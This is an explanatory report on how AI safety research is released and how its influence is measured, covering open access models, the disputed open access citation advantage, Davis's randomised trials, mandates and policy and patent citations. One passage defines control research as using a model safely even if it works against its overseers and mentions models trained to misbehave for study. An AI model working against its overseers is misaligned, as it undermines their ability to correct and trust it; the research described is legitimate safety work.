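# Open and restricted publication of AI safety research, and how its ideas spread

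## What can researchers choose when they release their work, and how is influence measured?

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some of it is technical, such as testing whether a language model will deceive its users or tracing the computations inside it. Some concerns governance, such as the rules a state might set for companies that train powerful models. People who could use the results include other researchers, officials, legislators and practitioners (those who build, test or deploy AI systems rather than mainly study their safety). How many of them a piece of work reaches depends partly on its quality and partly on how its author releases it.

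### Five separate choices

Authors can release their work in full or choose restricted dissemination, which means withholding the work, delaying or redacting it, or sharing it only with chosen readers. The usual reason for restricting it is an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information, such as a working method for stripping the safeguards from a model. Authors can still post a withheld paper later, but they cannot fully undo its release. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (2026) points out that arXiv, the free online repository where most machine learning researchers post their papers, requires a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" licence to distribute them.

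Whether readers must pay is a separate question, since a published paper can still be behind a paywall. Researchers also choose a venue, which may be a journal, a conference, arXiv, a discussion forum, a company's blog or a report from an institute or government. Venues differ in how fast they publish, who checks the work and who regularly reads them. Researchers can use more than one, and many post a preprint (a paper made public before or without peer review) on arXiv while they wait for a conference to decide. This is common enough that *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a study of who collaborates with whom, left out arXiv partly to avoid counting the same papers twice.

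Promotion is anything an author does to get the work noticed, such as posting a thread on social media, issuing a press release or giving a talk. Direct contact is narrower because the author chooses the reader, for example by emailing an engineer whose product has a flaw described in the work or briefing a legislator's staff.

Researchers can combine these choices in almost any way. A researcher can publish in a subscription journal and email the paper to the ten people who could act on it, or post it free on arXiv and tell nobody. Most studies of open access vary only the price of reading a paper, so their findings may not apply to the other choices.

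### Kinds of open access

An open access publication is free for anyone to read online, whether on the publisher's site or in a repository. The types of open access differ mainly in who pays. Under "gold" open access, the publisher makes the final version free, often after charging the author or the author's employer. *An Alignment Journal*, a post about plans for a new journal on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), puts the typical charge at $1,000 to $5,000. A "hybrid" journal sells subscriptions but makes individual papers free to read in return for a fee. Under "green" open access, the author puts a copy in a repository such as arXiv, whether or not the publisher's version is free. "Diamond" open access, the model planned for the new journal, charges neither reader nor author, so a funder has to cover the costs.

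The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes many of computing's journals and conference proceedings, made all its publications open access, and so free to read, from January 1, 2026. UKSG's *ACM now fully OA* describes a free Basic edition of ACM's digital library. However, ACM charges for a conference paper if the corresponding author's institution has no agreement with the association, unless the author gets a waiver or the conference pays.

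### From hearing of a work to acting on it

Making research free to read is a means to other goals. In *The academic impact of Open Science*, a review of 485 studies, Klebel, Traag and colleagues (2025) treat impact as the end of a chain of effects that runs from an intervention through its outputs and intermediate outcomes. They observe that large monitoring projects mostly track how widely open practices have spread, and seldom measure whether this brings the hoped-for results.

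For a paper to have influence, a person has to hear of it, be able to open it, read it, believe it, and then act on it. People drop out at each step, and the losses compound.

In an invented example, a thousand people could use a paper's result. Of these, 20% hear of it, 90% of those who hear of it can open it, 30% of those who can open it read it, and 10% of the readers believe it and act on it. The number who act is 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 5.4. The table shows what happens when the author changes one thing at a time.

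| Case | Hear of it | Can open it | Read it | Act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of those who hear can open it | 200 | 180 | 54 | 5.4 |
| The same paper, made free | 200 | 200 | 60 | 6.0 |
| The same paper, not made free, but twice as many hear of it | 400 | 360 | 108 | 10.8 |
| Only 40% of those who hear can open it | 200 | 80 | 24 | 2.4 |
| That paper, made free | 200 | 200 | 60 | 6.0 |

Free access multiplies the result by one divided by the share of people hearing of the work who could already open it. If 90% could, the result rises by 11%, and if 40% could, it rises by 150%. Doubling the number of people who hear of the work doubles the result, so free access adds more only when fewer than half of them could already open it. This comparison leaves out the time and money each option takes. Posting a free copy may take an hour, whereas an author may be unable to double a paper's audience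 whatever they spend or do.

The arithmetic also assumes that a change at one link leaves the others alone. That is doubtful, because people pass on papers that others can open. Some readers also now search through AI tools. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes one that draws only on open access literature, and a person who relies on it will probably never hear of a paywalled paper. Free access would then be worth more than the table suggests. It would be worth less if the people whom a paywall stops are mostly the mildly curious, who would not have read far anyway. Among the readers at the end of the chain, one who runs safety testing at a large AI company may matter more than the other four or five together.

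### What the usual measures capture

Download counts are a fairly poor measure of how often people open a paper. A person or program can download a file without anyone reading it, and a count from one site leaves out copies downloaded from others. But download counts do include people who never write papers. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* cites a finding that by 2016 about 53% of arXiv's users were themselves authors, which leaves about 47% who were not.

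A citation shows that another author thought the work worth mentioning, whether to build on it, dismiss it or give background. If an engineer reads a paper and adds a test to a product, the citation count doesn't change. Still, the 485 studies that Klebel and colleagues gathered, 233 of them about open access, report citations more than any other kind of impact. Citations are easy to study because databases record them automatically.

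Even as a measure of academic attention, citation counts depend heavily on which papers are included. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, found an average of 28 citations per AI safety article, against 16 for AI articles in general. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, counted 3,971 citations to 608 works, or about 6.5 each. ETO used a very broad definition of AI safety that took in about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, while Azmi and colleagues searched the Scopus database for the phrases "AI safety" and "safe AI". Over half of the works they found date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, too recent to have gathered many citations. Neither average measures whether the research changed how anyone built a system.

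A policy citation is a reference to a research publication in a document by a government, an international body or a think tank. Policy citations are a more direct measure of influence on decisions than academic citations, but officials often pick up ideas from meetings or colleagues without citing anything. They may also cite a paper to justify a decision they had already made, and a think tank's report can go unread.

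Most safety researchers ultimately want to change decisions, such as by persuading a company to delay a release or a legislature to rewrite a clause. This influence is also the hardest kind to measure. Evaluators have to establish what the company or legislature would have done without the research, usually from interviews and documents, and the people interviewed have reasons to flatter themselves or the researcher. Such changes are also rare, so a study that counts them seldom has enough cases for firm statistics.

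### Separating cause from selection

If free papers collect more citations than paywalled ones, free access may be the cause, but self-selection could also explain the gap. Better papers, or papers by authors with more money and larger networks, may end up in open access more often, and they would have been cited more even behind a paywall. In machine learning, authors who are proud of a result have strong reason to post it early and widely, so any difference in citations between posted and unposted papers would partly reflect the authors' own judgement of their work, as well as any effect of posting on arXiv.

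A randomised trial deals with this by assigning the treatment by chance, so that the groups compared are alike on average. Philip Davis ran trials of this kind on free access to journal articles. Researchers can also draw lots to decide which papers to promote or which officials to brief. A trial is less reliable when readers can get around the assignment. If half the "paywalled" papers have a free copy elsewhere, the trial compares free papers with a group that is half free, and will tend to understate the effect of access. A trial of paywalls in machine learning would have this problem.

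When researchers can't assign access at random, they can sometimes use a natural experiment, an event that changes access for some works and not others. ACM's switch to open access in January 2026 is a candidate. Researchers could track citations to ACM's older, formerly paywalled papers before and after the switch, and compare them with citations over the same months to similar papers from a publisher that kept its paywall. The comparison would be reliable only if citations to the two sets would otherwise have followed the same trend.

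### Where AI safety work appears, and how much of it is free

The big machine learning conferences now publish a good deal of safety research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes using a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the three main conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). The model labeled 2,328 of them as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure doesn't include NeurIPS, which was still to come.

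Conferences publish only part of AI safety research. The same count found just nine papers on control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its overseers, and five on "model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study them. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* acknowledges that workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts make up a large part of safety work. Safety research often appears first on arXiv, according to *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the peer-reviewed literature. *Methodology* describes how a yearly survey of technical safety work is compiled. The compilers search arXiv and go through every post on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, and every AI post on LessWrong. Their 2025 survey has about 800 links, up from about 300 the year before, partly because they looked harder.

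Companies also publish research on their own sites. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* (2026) counted 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, on all topics. Research also appears in official reports, such as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio (2026) and 91 co-authors, which has a British government report number and is also free on arXiv.

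Nearly all of this work is free to read. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, found that about 80% of papers from the three conferences in 2022 to 2024 have an arXiv copy, with every conference and year between 79% and 85%. That figure covers machine learning in general, and safety papers may differ somewhat. It also understates how many papers are free, because the conferences post free copies themselves. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of errors in AI papers, drew its sample of 2,500 published papers from OpenReview, a public site that hosts papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. The free share of main-conference safety papers must therefore be close to 100%. Forum posts and company blogs are also free. For science as a whole, *Rethinking the AI Scientist* cites estimates that 46% to 50% of new literature is open access.

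Some AI safety research is still published behind paywalls. Of the 608 works that Azmi and colleagues found in Scopus, 57% were in journals, books or book series. The most common source was Springer's *Lecture Notes in Computer Science*, with 50 items, and the philosophy journal *Philosophical Studies* had 12. Publishers charge for access to much of what appears in such places, though authors often post a free copy elsewhere, and the study did not count how many of the 608 were free. Philosophers and governance scholars therefore have more reason to think about price than people who train models. The new alignment journal requires a public preprint of every submission, except for kinds of paper that the repositories don't accept, according to *The Alignment Journal*, a later post on the journal's scope and staff.

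For most technical safety work, then, nearly 100% of interested people can already open the paper, a higher share than in the first row of the table, so making papers free would do little to increase access. Evidence on how people hear about research, and on what makes them believe it and act on it, is more relevant to a safety researcher's choices than the much larger literature on paywalls.

Some research is never released, and counts of published papers don't measure how much. *Methodology* notes that the yearly survey uses only public information, and it has a separate heading for organisations that were active in 2025 but had no public safety output that its compilers knew of. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* relays second-hand accounts from safety researchers at DeepMind who find it harder to get permission to publish.

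## Does free access make other researchers cite a paper more?

In many fields, free papers get more citations than paywalled ones. *Is the open access citation advantage real?* (Langham-Putrow, Bakker and Riegelman, 2021) traces this observation to a 2001 study of computer science by Lawrence, who concluded that free online availability "substantially increases a paper's impact". Researchers call the gap the open access citation advantage, and they still disagree about whether free access causes it. If something else does, an author who pays a publisher's fee to make a paper free gains no citations from it.

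### How self-selection creates a gap

Free papers can average more citations than paywalled ones even if access has no effect on citations, because authors may make their strong papers free more often than their weak ones. Suppose that half of all papers are strong and get 20 citations each, and the other half are weak and get 10 each, whether or not they are free. If authors make 60% of the strong papers and 40% of the weak ones free, then of every 100 papers, 30 strong and 20 weak ones are free, and these average (30 × 20 + 20 × 10) / 50 = 16 citations. The 20 strong and 30 weak papers behind the paywall average 14, so free papers appear to have a 14% citation advantage. If authors made 80% of the strong papers and 20% of the weak ones free, the averages would be 18 and 12, and the apparent advantage would be 50%.

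Comparing strong papers only with other strong papers would remove the false gap. But no database records how strong a paper is, so researchers adjust for things it does record, such as the journal, the number of authors and the number of grants. This accounts for part of the difference. But when an author posts a result because it seems unusually important, the database doesn't record that judgment, so the adjustment misses it.

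Timing can also create a citation gap. Posting a preprint a year before the journal version appears gives readers an extra year to cite the work. This gain comes from early release, so a paper that becomes free only on the day of publication gets none of it. *Studies on access* (2009), a review of the early literature, lists one study that attributed the whole citation gap to self-selection and early release. It lists another, on papers with a copy on arXiv, that attributed the gap to a difference in quality between the papers authors posted and those they did not.

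### Davis's randomised trials

Philip Davis began the randomised trials as a doctoral student in communication at Cornell University. *Open access publishing, article downloads, and citations* (Davis, Lewenstein and colleagues, 2008) covered 1,619 research articles and reviews published in 11 of the American Physiological Society's journals between January and April 2007. With the society's permission, the researchers picked 247 at random to be free from the day of publication. The other 1,372 stayed behind the society's usual one-year paywall. The journals' editors had no part in the choice, and authors could opt out, but none did.

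Free access clearly increased downloads, and probably readership. Over the first six months, the free papers had 89% more downloads of the full text as a web page, 42% more PDF downloads and 23% more unique visitors. They had 24% fewer downloads of the abstract, probably because people who could open the whole paper needed the summary less. These figures exclude known robots, such as those that index pages for search engines. Including them would have added another 83% to the full-text downloads of the free papers.

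The extra readers did not lead to more citations. Nine to 12 months after publication, 59% of the free papers had been cited, compared with 63% of the paywalled ones. After adjusting for journal, article type, length and several other features, Davis and colleagues estimated that free access lowered the number of citations by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% fewer to 10% more. They had planned the trial to detect a difference of about 20%, far smaller than the gaps of 200% to 700% that earlier studies had routinely reported.

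In *Open access, readership, citations*, Davis (2011) then reported a larger trial that followed 712 free papers and 2,533 paywalled ones for three years, across 36 journals in the sciences, social sciences and humanities. Again, the free papers had more downloads and reached more people in the first year, but were cited no more often and no earlier. In the physiology journals, free papers averaged 10.6 citations after 36 months (95% interval 9.2 to 12.0) and paywalled papers averaged 10.7 (9.6 to 11.8), according to Davis's results as quoted in a mailing-list post, *Davis study still lacks self-selection control group*.

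Davis's explanation is that paywalls seldom stop the people who write scientific papers, because most of them work at research universities with good libraries. Those without a subscription can often get a copy from a collaborator, Davis told an interviewer, according to Physics Today's *Open access boosts downloads but not citations* (2011). Some authors also cite papers without opening them, either relying on the abstract, which is normally free, or copying references from other papers. If this explanation is right, the extra downloads came mainly from people who read research but rarely publish any.

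### The dispute over the trials

Two critics responded within days of the first trial. Stevan Harnad, an information scientist at the University of Southampton, had long urged researchers to self-archive their papers (green open access). Gunther Eysenbach edited an open access medical journal and had reported a citation advantage himself.

Harnad and Eysenbach both thought that a year was too short to detect a citation advantage. Harnad (2008), in *Davis et al's 1-year Study of Self-Selection Bias*, complained that Davis had announced a four-year study but published after one year, when most studies find no advantage that early. He also expected the extra downloads to lead to citations later, because he and two colleagues had found that downloads in the first six months predict citations at least a year and a half after that. Eysenbach compared the study to a trial that measures pain one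 minute after giving patients a painkiller, in comments reprinted in Open Access News' *More on OA, downloads, and citations* (2008).

Davis and colleagues answered this by citing Eysenbach's own work. *Citation Advantage of Open Access Articles* (Eysenbach, 2006) compared 212 papers in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) whose authors had paid to make them free with 1,280 whose authors had not, and found a difference in citations within four to 10 months. Eysenbach replied that PNAS papers are cited unusually quickly.

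Harnad attributed the early null result to noise in first-year citation counts. But noise widens the confidence interval, and the one-year interval already excluded a gain of much more than 10%. A large effect could have been missed only if free access raised late citations but not early ones. That could happen if the first people to cite a paper work in well-funded laboratories on the same problem, and people at poorer institutions find it later. The three-year results count against this too, and Harnad (2010), in a mailing-list post titled *Open Access*, agreed that finding no effect after three years is a failure to replicate the citation advantage.

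Harnad still thought the sample too small. Davis (2010), in the same exchange, replied that an experiment takes a lot of work to set up, whereas observational studies are largely automated and can gather huge samples. If the groups differ to begin with, a huge sample only measures the false gap more precisely. But sample size did limit what Davis could detect. The intervals for the physiology journals at 36 months imply a margin of error of roughly 17% in either direction, if we treat the two averages as independent, so Davis could have missed a gain of 10% or 15%. The full set of 36 journals had twice as many papers, so its margin was probably somewhat narrower.

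Eysenbach, in a response in The BMJ's *Open access to research* (2008), also doubted that the data could reveal any effect. Papers featured on a journal's cover or in a press release should get more citations, but in the first trial they did not. However, only 11 papers had been on a cover and five in a press release, too few to show much. Review articles, papers with more references and papers in journals with a higher impact factor did get significantly more citations, so the counts were not purely random.

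Some papers in the paywalled group also had free copies online. Davis and colleagues searched the web and found only 20 such copies among the 1,619 papers. Eysenbach thought this suspiciously low, because 10.6% of the comparison papers in the PNAS study had a free copy. Even that rate would have changed the measured effect only slightly. If free access raised citations by 20%, and a tenth of the paywalled papers were free, the trial would have shown a gain of about 18%.

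A more serious problem is that most of the comparison papers became free on the journals' own sites after 12 months, as Harnad (2011) noted in a reply to Davis. The three-year results therefore compare papers that were free throughout with papers that were free for about two of the three years. Suppose free access gives a paper 20% more citations than it would get behind a permanent paywall, and a third of the citations in the first three years come from people who found the paper in its first year. The trial would then show a gain of only about 7%, well inside its margin of error. The one-year results don't have this flaw, since the comparison papers were closed for nearly the whole period, but they cover only the earliest citations.

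Harnad's main objection was that Davis's results did not show that self-selection explains the usual citation advantage. To show this, Davis would have had to find the advantage among papers that authors had chosen to make free, in the same journals and years, and then show that it vanished among papers made free at random. Davis could not make this comparison because the 20 self-archived papers were too few, and the estimated effect of self-archiving ranged from 47% fewer citations to 55% more.

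Davis did study author choice in *Author-choice open access publishing in the biological and medical literature* (2008), which covers 11 other journals whose authors could make a paper free. It reports a 17% citation advantage for free papers overall, but the advantage was significant in only two of the journals. A gap of 17% is about the smallest that the physiology trial could have detected after three years, so Harnad was right that the trials don't prove that self-selection caused the gaps in other studies. But an author who wants to know whether freeing a paper will bring citations doesn't need that proof. The randomised comparison tested the effect directly, and any gain was too small for Davis to find.

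### Evidence from mandates and from changes in access

Another way to avoid self-selection is to study universities and institutes that require their researchers to post free copies of their papers, since those researchers can't post only their best work. In *Self-Selected or Mandated, Open Access Increases Citation Impact for Higher Quality Research*, Gargouri, Hajjem and colleagues (2010) compared papers from four institutions with such a rule against papers whose authors had posted them by choice. Harnad, a co-author, reports in *Correlation, Causation, and the Weight of Evidence* that the citation advantage was as large under the mandates as without them. This held when the team left out CERN, the physics laboratory, and also when it left out Southampton's computer science department, the two that a critic could most easily call elite.

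The mandate study's weakness is that only 60% to 70% of papers at the four institutions complied. Harnad acknowledged that authors might be failing to post their weaker papers, but argued that the advantage should then at least shrink under a mandate, because authors posting by choice cover only 5% to 25% of papers. In fact, the advantage can grow under a mandate even if access has no effect on citations. If authors who are free to choose post 20% of the strong papers from the earlier example and 10% of the weak ones, the free papers will average 13% more citations than the closed ones. If a mandate then raises posting to 80% of the strong papers and 50% of the weak, or 65% overall, the advantage grows to 26%, because the papers still closed are now mostly weak. Even if the researcher compares the mandated papers with the closed papers from before the mandate, the advantage falls only to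 10%. The mandate study therefore weakens the self-selection explanation less than Harnad supposed, and compliance close to 100% would make it much more convincing.

Economists have looked instead for differences in access that don't depend on how good a paper is. Gaulé and Maystre (2011), in *Getting Cited*, studied biology papers in PNAS and used differences in how easily authors could pay the fee for free access. They found no clear effect on citations, though they couldn't rule out a small one. McCabe and Snyder (2014), in *Identifying the Effect of Open Access on Citations Using a Panel of Science Journals*, followed the same journals as their access changed, so a journal's lasting reputation couldn't explain the result. They estimated that free access increased citations by about 8% on average, but the benefit was concentrated in the top-ranked journals, and the lowest-ranked ones lost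 citations. An 8% effect is compatible with Davis's trials, which were too small to detect it.

The online *Astrophysical Journal* was free until the start of 1998, when it began requiring a subscription. According to Physics World's *Study queries open access benefits*, Michael Kurtz of Harvard University found that papers from 1997 received no more citations than papers from 1998, after accounting for other factors. Nearly all research astronomers had a subscription, so the requirement kept out few people who might have cited the papers.

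Free access should matter more where subscriptions are scarce, as foreign science books were for American researchers until a wartime programme reprinted them cheaply. In *Open Access and Global Participation in Science*, Evans and Reimer (2009) tracked citations to journal articles as the articles came online. They found that free access had a modest effect overall, but roughly twice the effect among authors in poorer countries. The Scientist's *Online access = more citations* reports that the effect was greatest in the life sciences and not significant in physics, chemistry or the social sciences. Evans and Reimer attributed this to the habit of sharing preprints in those fields. Putting an article online, even behind a paywall, had a larger effect than making it free.

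### Many studies with the same flaw

Langham-Putrow and colleagues searched 17 databases for studies of whether open access increases citations. Of 134 studies, 64 found an advantage, 37 found none, 32 found one only in part of their sample and one was inconclusive. The results varied too much to combine into an average. Defenders of the citation advantage often point to the number of studies that find it. Harnad told Physics World that those studies outnumbered the rest by eight to one, a much higher ratio than the review found.

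Only two of the 134 studies were randomised. Langham-Putrow and colleagues judged just three to have a low overall risk of bias. Of these, one found an advantage, one found none and one found it in part of its sample. The number of studies that found an advantage is weak evidence, because nearly all the studies compare papers that authors chose to make free with papers they did not. They therefore share a bias that will tend to make them agree whether or not free access increases citations. Studies of self-archived papers found an advantage most often, in 18 cases out of 25, compared with 21 out of 53 for papers free from the publisher. Self-selection would produce this pattern if authors are choosier about what they post themselves, although the difference was not statistically significant.

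Klebel and colleagues' 2025 review of 485 studies found that most studies of open science report positive or mixed effects. But they set out to map what researchers have studied and did not try to weigh the causal evidence systematically, so the review doesn't settle whether free access increases a paper's citations, or by how much.

### What statistical adjustment cannot remove

*Does Open Access Really Increase Impact?* (Maddi and Sapinho, 2022) compared about 3.5 million open access papers from 2010 to 2020 with paywalled papers, weighting the paywalled ones to resemble the free ones in year, discipline, journal impact, number of funders and several other respects. Access was not randomly assigned, although the subtitle calls the study a "randomized analysis". Papers in fully open access journals received up to about 20% fewer citations than comparable paywalled papers. Papers in subscription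 journals whose authors had paid to make them free received more citations, but that advantage fell from 70% for papers from 2016 to 9% for those from 2020.

Maddi and Sapinho wonder whether pirate sites such as Sci-Hub, which became much better known around 2016, made paywalls irrelevant. If so, even a real citation advantage from the 2000s would overstate the effect of free access now. The advantage may also have fallen because their data end in March 2021, which gave papers from 2020 at most 15 months to gather citations. Funders and institutions also paid to make more and more papers free over the decade, so the free papers may have become more like other papers.

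In *An Analysis of the Effects of Open Science Indicators on Citations*, Colavizza, Cadwallader and Hrynaszkiewicz (2026) matched 576,537 publications by French researchers from 2020 to 2022 with citation counts from July 2024. Their model estimates the associations of open access and preprints with citations separately. It adjusts for the number of authors and references, the date, language, type of publication and field, and whether the authors shared data or software. Across all fields, open access was associated with 8.6% more citations and a preprint with 19% more. Among journal articles, the results varied widely by field. The paper also gives separate figures for computer science.

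| Field | Open access | Preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Medical research | +13.5% | +17.7% |
| Physical sciences and astronomy | −9.7% | +24.9% |
| Social sciences | −11.2% | −3.8% |
| Engineering | −17.3% | +23.1% |
| Computer and information sciences | −17.8% | +22.0% |

The 18% lower citation figure for free computer science papers is probably due to the journals they appeared in rather than the lack of a paywall. The free and closed papers appeared in different journals, and some of the closed journals are prominent. As Colavizza and colleagues acknowledge, the model doesn't include the journal's standing, the authors' reputation or the quality of the research. These omissions also affect the 22% figure for preprints, which includes the benefit of being available earlier. The two effects multiply in this model, so a free computer science article with a preprint would get about as many citations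 as a closed one without a preprint (1.22 × 0.822 = 1.003 times as many). The figures also leave out conference papers, where most machine learning research appears.

Joshi and Croft (2026) found the opposite association in one of these fields. *Open Science in Astrophysics* examined 53,194 peer-reviewed papers from 2021 to 2025 and reported that open-access papers had 26% more citations, after adjusting for age, number of authors, number of grants, length and subfield. Joshi and Croft did not adjust for the journal, and they name journal prestige as the most likely remaining cause of the gap.

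The 26% figure is also distorted because Joshi and Croft could not measure the length of closed papers and entered it as zero. Longer papers get more citations in their model, so part of the difference between free and closed papers is counted as an effect of length. A typical free paper in their sample has about 58,000 characters, which by their equation multiplies its expected citations by about 2.1. Combined with the 26% for access, this gives it about 2.7 times the expected citations of a closed paper. The 26% alone compares a closed paper with a free paper that has no text. Joshi and Croft suggest in one passage that the length variable absorbs some of the access advantage, and in another that it makes the 26% slightly too high. The first is correct, but a gap of 2.7 times is far too large for paywalls to have caused in a field where most researchers have subscriptions and can look for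 a copy on arXiv.

The result probably reflects how unusual the closed papers are. About 80% of the papers in the sample were free, and Joshi and Croft observe that the closed ones in astrophysics tend to come from less prestigious venues. The problem is worse in AI safety, where nearly every author posts a free copy. The few papers without one are unusual in other ways, so comparing the two groups gives very little evidence about the effect of access.

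### The likely size in AI safety

Nearly all technical safety papers are already free, so paying a publisher for open access can hardly raise their citations. Evidence from astrophysics supports this. Free papers in that field had about twice as many citations as others, but by Harnad's account Kurtz and a colleague found that most of the difference came from posting preprints early, as much as a year before publication, and some from better authors being more likely to post. A safety researcher who waits for a conference's decision before posting may therefore lose citations. The size of the loss is uncertain, because the 22% figure for computer science preprints includes any effect of self-selection.

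Davis's trials and the economists' studies suggest that posting free copies of the philosophy and governance papers that have none would increase their academic citations by 0 to 15%, and most likely by less than 10%. The increase could be larger in AI safety than in physiology. Davis's explanation depends on the people who cite papers having good libraries, which independent researchers and those at small nonprofits may lack. Physiologists in 2007 also expected paywalls, whereas machine learning readers who meet one can usually turn to a similar paper that is free. No study has measured either effect in AI safety. Readers can also get paywalled papers from pirate sites or by emailing the author, which makes the increase from posting a free copy smaller.

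Even a 10% gain would add only two citations to a paper that would otherwise get 20. Gold open access usually costs $1,000 to $5,000, so each extra citation would cost $500 to $2,500. If the journal allows it, the author can get the same two citations by posting the manuscript in a repository for free.

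## Who reads free research outside universities?

Free papers get more downloads than paywalled ones, but few if any extra citations. Davis suggested that free access most benefits "communities of practice", who use research but rarely publish any. In AI safety, these would include engineers, officials and journalists. The trials could not test this, because download counts don't show readers' jobs. Other researchers have looked for evidence of such readers, mainly by counting mentions of papers in news stories, patents and policy documents.

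### Mentions outside academic journals

Taylor (2026), in *Evaluating open access advantages for citations and altmetrics (2011–2021)*, compared free and closed papers among 33.2 million journal articles. For each publication year, Taylor divided the share of free papers with at least one mention by the share of closed papers with at least one. A ratio of 2 means free papers were twice as likely as closed papers to have a mention.

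| Source of the mention | 2011 papers | 2015 papers | 2019 papers | 2021 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other research papers | 1.09 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| News | 2.32 | 2.40 | 2.23 | 1.93 |
| Blogs | 2.48 | 2.42 | 2.54 | 2.22 |
| Twitter | 1.98 | 1.74 | 1.49 | 1.38 |
| Wikipedia | 2.06 | 2.02 | 1.85 | 1.80 |
| Patents | 1.49 | 1.46 | 1.44 | 1.87 |
| Policy documents | 1.63 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 3.38 |

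These figures seem to support Davis. Free papers were about twice as likely as closed ones to be cited in a policy document, but no more likely to be cited by another researcher, at least among recent papers.

However, the two ratios aren't directly comparable. More than 81% of the 2011 papers in the life and physical sciences had at least one academic citation, so their academic ratio could hardly exceed 1.2 even if every free paper had one. Average citation counts have no such ceiling, and on that measure the two ratios for 2011 papers are much closer: free papers averaged 1.62 times as many academic citations as closed ones and 1.84 times as many policy citations. For 2019 papers, the ratios were 1.15 for academic citations and 2.95 for policy citations. The academic ratio fell to 1.08 for 2021 papers.

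Policy citations are also rare. Among social science papers from 2011, about 5% of the free ones and 4% of the closed ones had any. In medicine, the shares were about 5% for free papers and 2% to 3% for closed ones. In engineering, the physical sciences and the humanities, the share was below 1% for both, so even doubling it would add less than one cited paper per hundred.

Some of the mentions come from inside universities. Taylor cites a finding that academics write about half of the tweets that link to journal articles. Other mentions involve little reading. For physical science papers from 2016 onwards, the blog ratio jumped from about 2.5 to more than 5, largely because a semi-automated site had begun posting about astronomy preprints. One paper on asteroids had 25,000 Wikipedia citations because many of the asteroids it describes have their own page.

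### Why the gaps may not come from access

Taylor's ratios are associations, because nobody assigned access at random and the ratios don't adjust for a paper's journal, authors or topic. The pandemic shows how much topic can matter. Publishers made COVID-19 research free and governments needed it, so the policy ratio rose from 2.13 for 2019 papers to 3.42 for 2020 papers. Something similar could happen on a smaller scale in any year if the funders that require free access also tend to pay for research that governments want.

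*Which kind of research papers influence policymaking*, published in *Science and Public Policy*, found that policy documents more often cite papers that appeared in highly cited journals or received news and blog coverage. A free paper in a prominent journal may therefore owe its policy citations to the journal's standing rather than to free access.

Taylor doubts that self-selection explains the citation gaps. If authors had been making only their best papers free, the gaps should have shrunk as the free share grew from 32% to 55%, and shrunk most in the disciplines that changed fastest. Taylor says the life and medical sciences changed fastest, and finds the largest gaps there. But by Taylor's own figures, the free share rose by only 18 percentage points in the life sciences, tied for the smallest rise among the six disciplines. It rose by 27 points in the social sciences, where the citation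 advantage became a disadvantage for recent papers, as self-selection would predict. It also rose by 27 points in the humanities, but the citation advantage there grew, so the data are inconclusive.

The trends over time are uncertain too, because Taylor took all the counts on one day, February 5, 2023. Papers from 2011 had at least 11 years to collect mentions, while papers from 2021 had one or two. Suppose officials cite free papers sooner, so that policy documents have cited 2% of free papers and 1% of closed ones after two years, and 5% and 4% after ten years. The ratio would be 2 for the newer papers and 1.25 for the older ones, even if officials' habits had not changed. Taylor suggests that officials are gradually getting used to citing open access journals, which is possible, but counts from a single day can't distinguish that from the effect of the papers' age.

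Taylor works for Digital Science, which owns both databases used in the study. The company sells counts of this kind and so benefits if people take them seriously, though it has no obvious reason to want free papers to get higher counts.

A smaller study, *Open Access Advantages as a Function of the Discipline* (Hadad and Aharony, 2023), examined 584 publications by 40 Israeli researchers in fields from physics and computer science to history. It found no significant overall difference between free and closed papers in academic citations or online mentions. Taylor describes it as finding no policy advantage for free medical papers, which misstates the sample. At the rates in Taylor's data, perhaps 5 to 30 of the 584 publications would have a policy citation, too few to reliably detect even a doubling. The study is therefore weak evidence against a policy advantage, in medicine or any other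 field.

### Patents before and after a mandate

Better evidence comes from rules that made papers free regardless of their quality. In April 2008, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began requiring papers from research it funds to be free on PubMed Central, a public repository, within 12 months of publication. Bryan and Ozcan treated this as a natural experiment in *The Impact of Open Access Mandates on Invention* (2021). The rule raised the share of funded papers that were free by 50 percentage points, and patents then cited NIH-funded research 12% to 27% more often. If access caused the whole increase, the gain for a paper that went from closed to free was about twice as large (24% to 54%).

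Bryan and Ozcan counted citations in the text of patents, where inventors describe what they drew on. The front page also lists earlier work, but largely for legal reasons. *In-Text Patent Citations*, by Bryan, Ozcan and Sampat, found that only 24% of the academic articles cited on front pages are also cited in the text.

A second mandate had a similar effect. From October 2014 the US Department of Energy required its 17 national laboratories to publish their peer-reviewed papers without a paywall. Using more than 300,000 papers from 2012 to 2018, Probst, Lohmann and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of open access mandates on scientific research and technological development*, found that patents used the laboratories' papers 42% more, with small firms gaining the most. Academic citations did not increase. Davis had predicted this pattern of greater use by inventors but not by academics.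 Cambridge Judge Business School's *Clean energy* (2023) reports that citations on patents' front pages, which lawyers are more likely to add, did not rise significantly. Journal prices could explain the small firms' gain. ElSabry and Sumikura (2020), in *Does open access to academic research help small, science-based companies?*, concluded from pharmaceutical companies' patents that high prices hurt many small firms, though working with a university can help them get around the problem.

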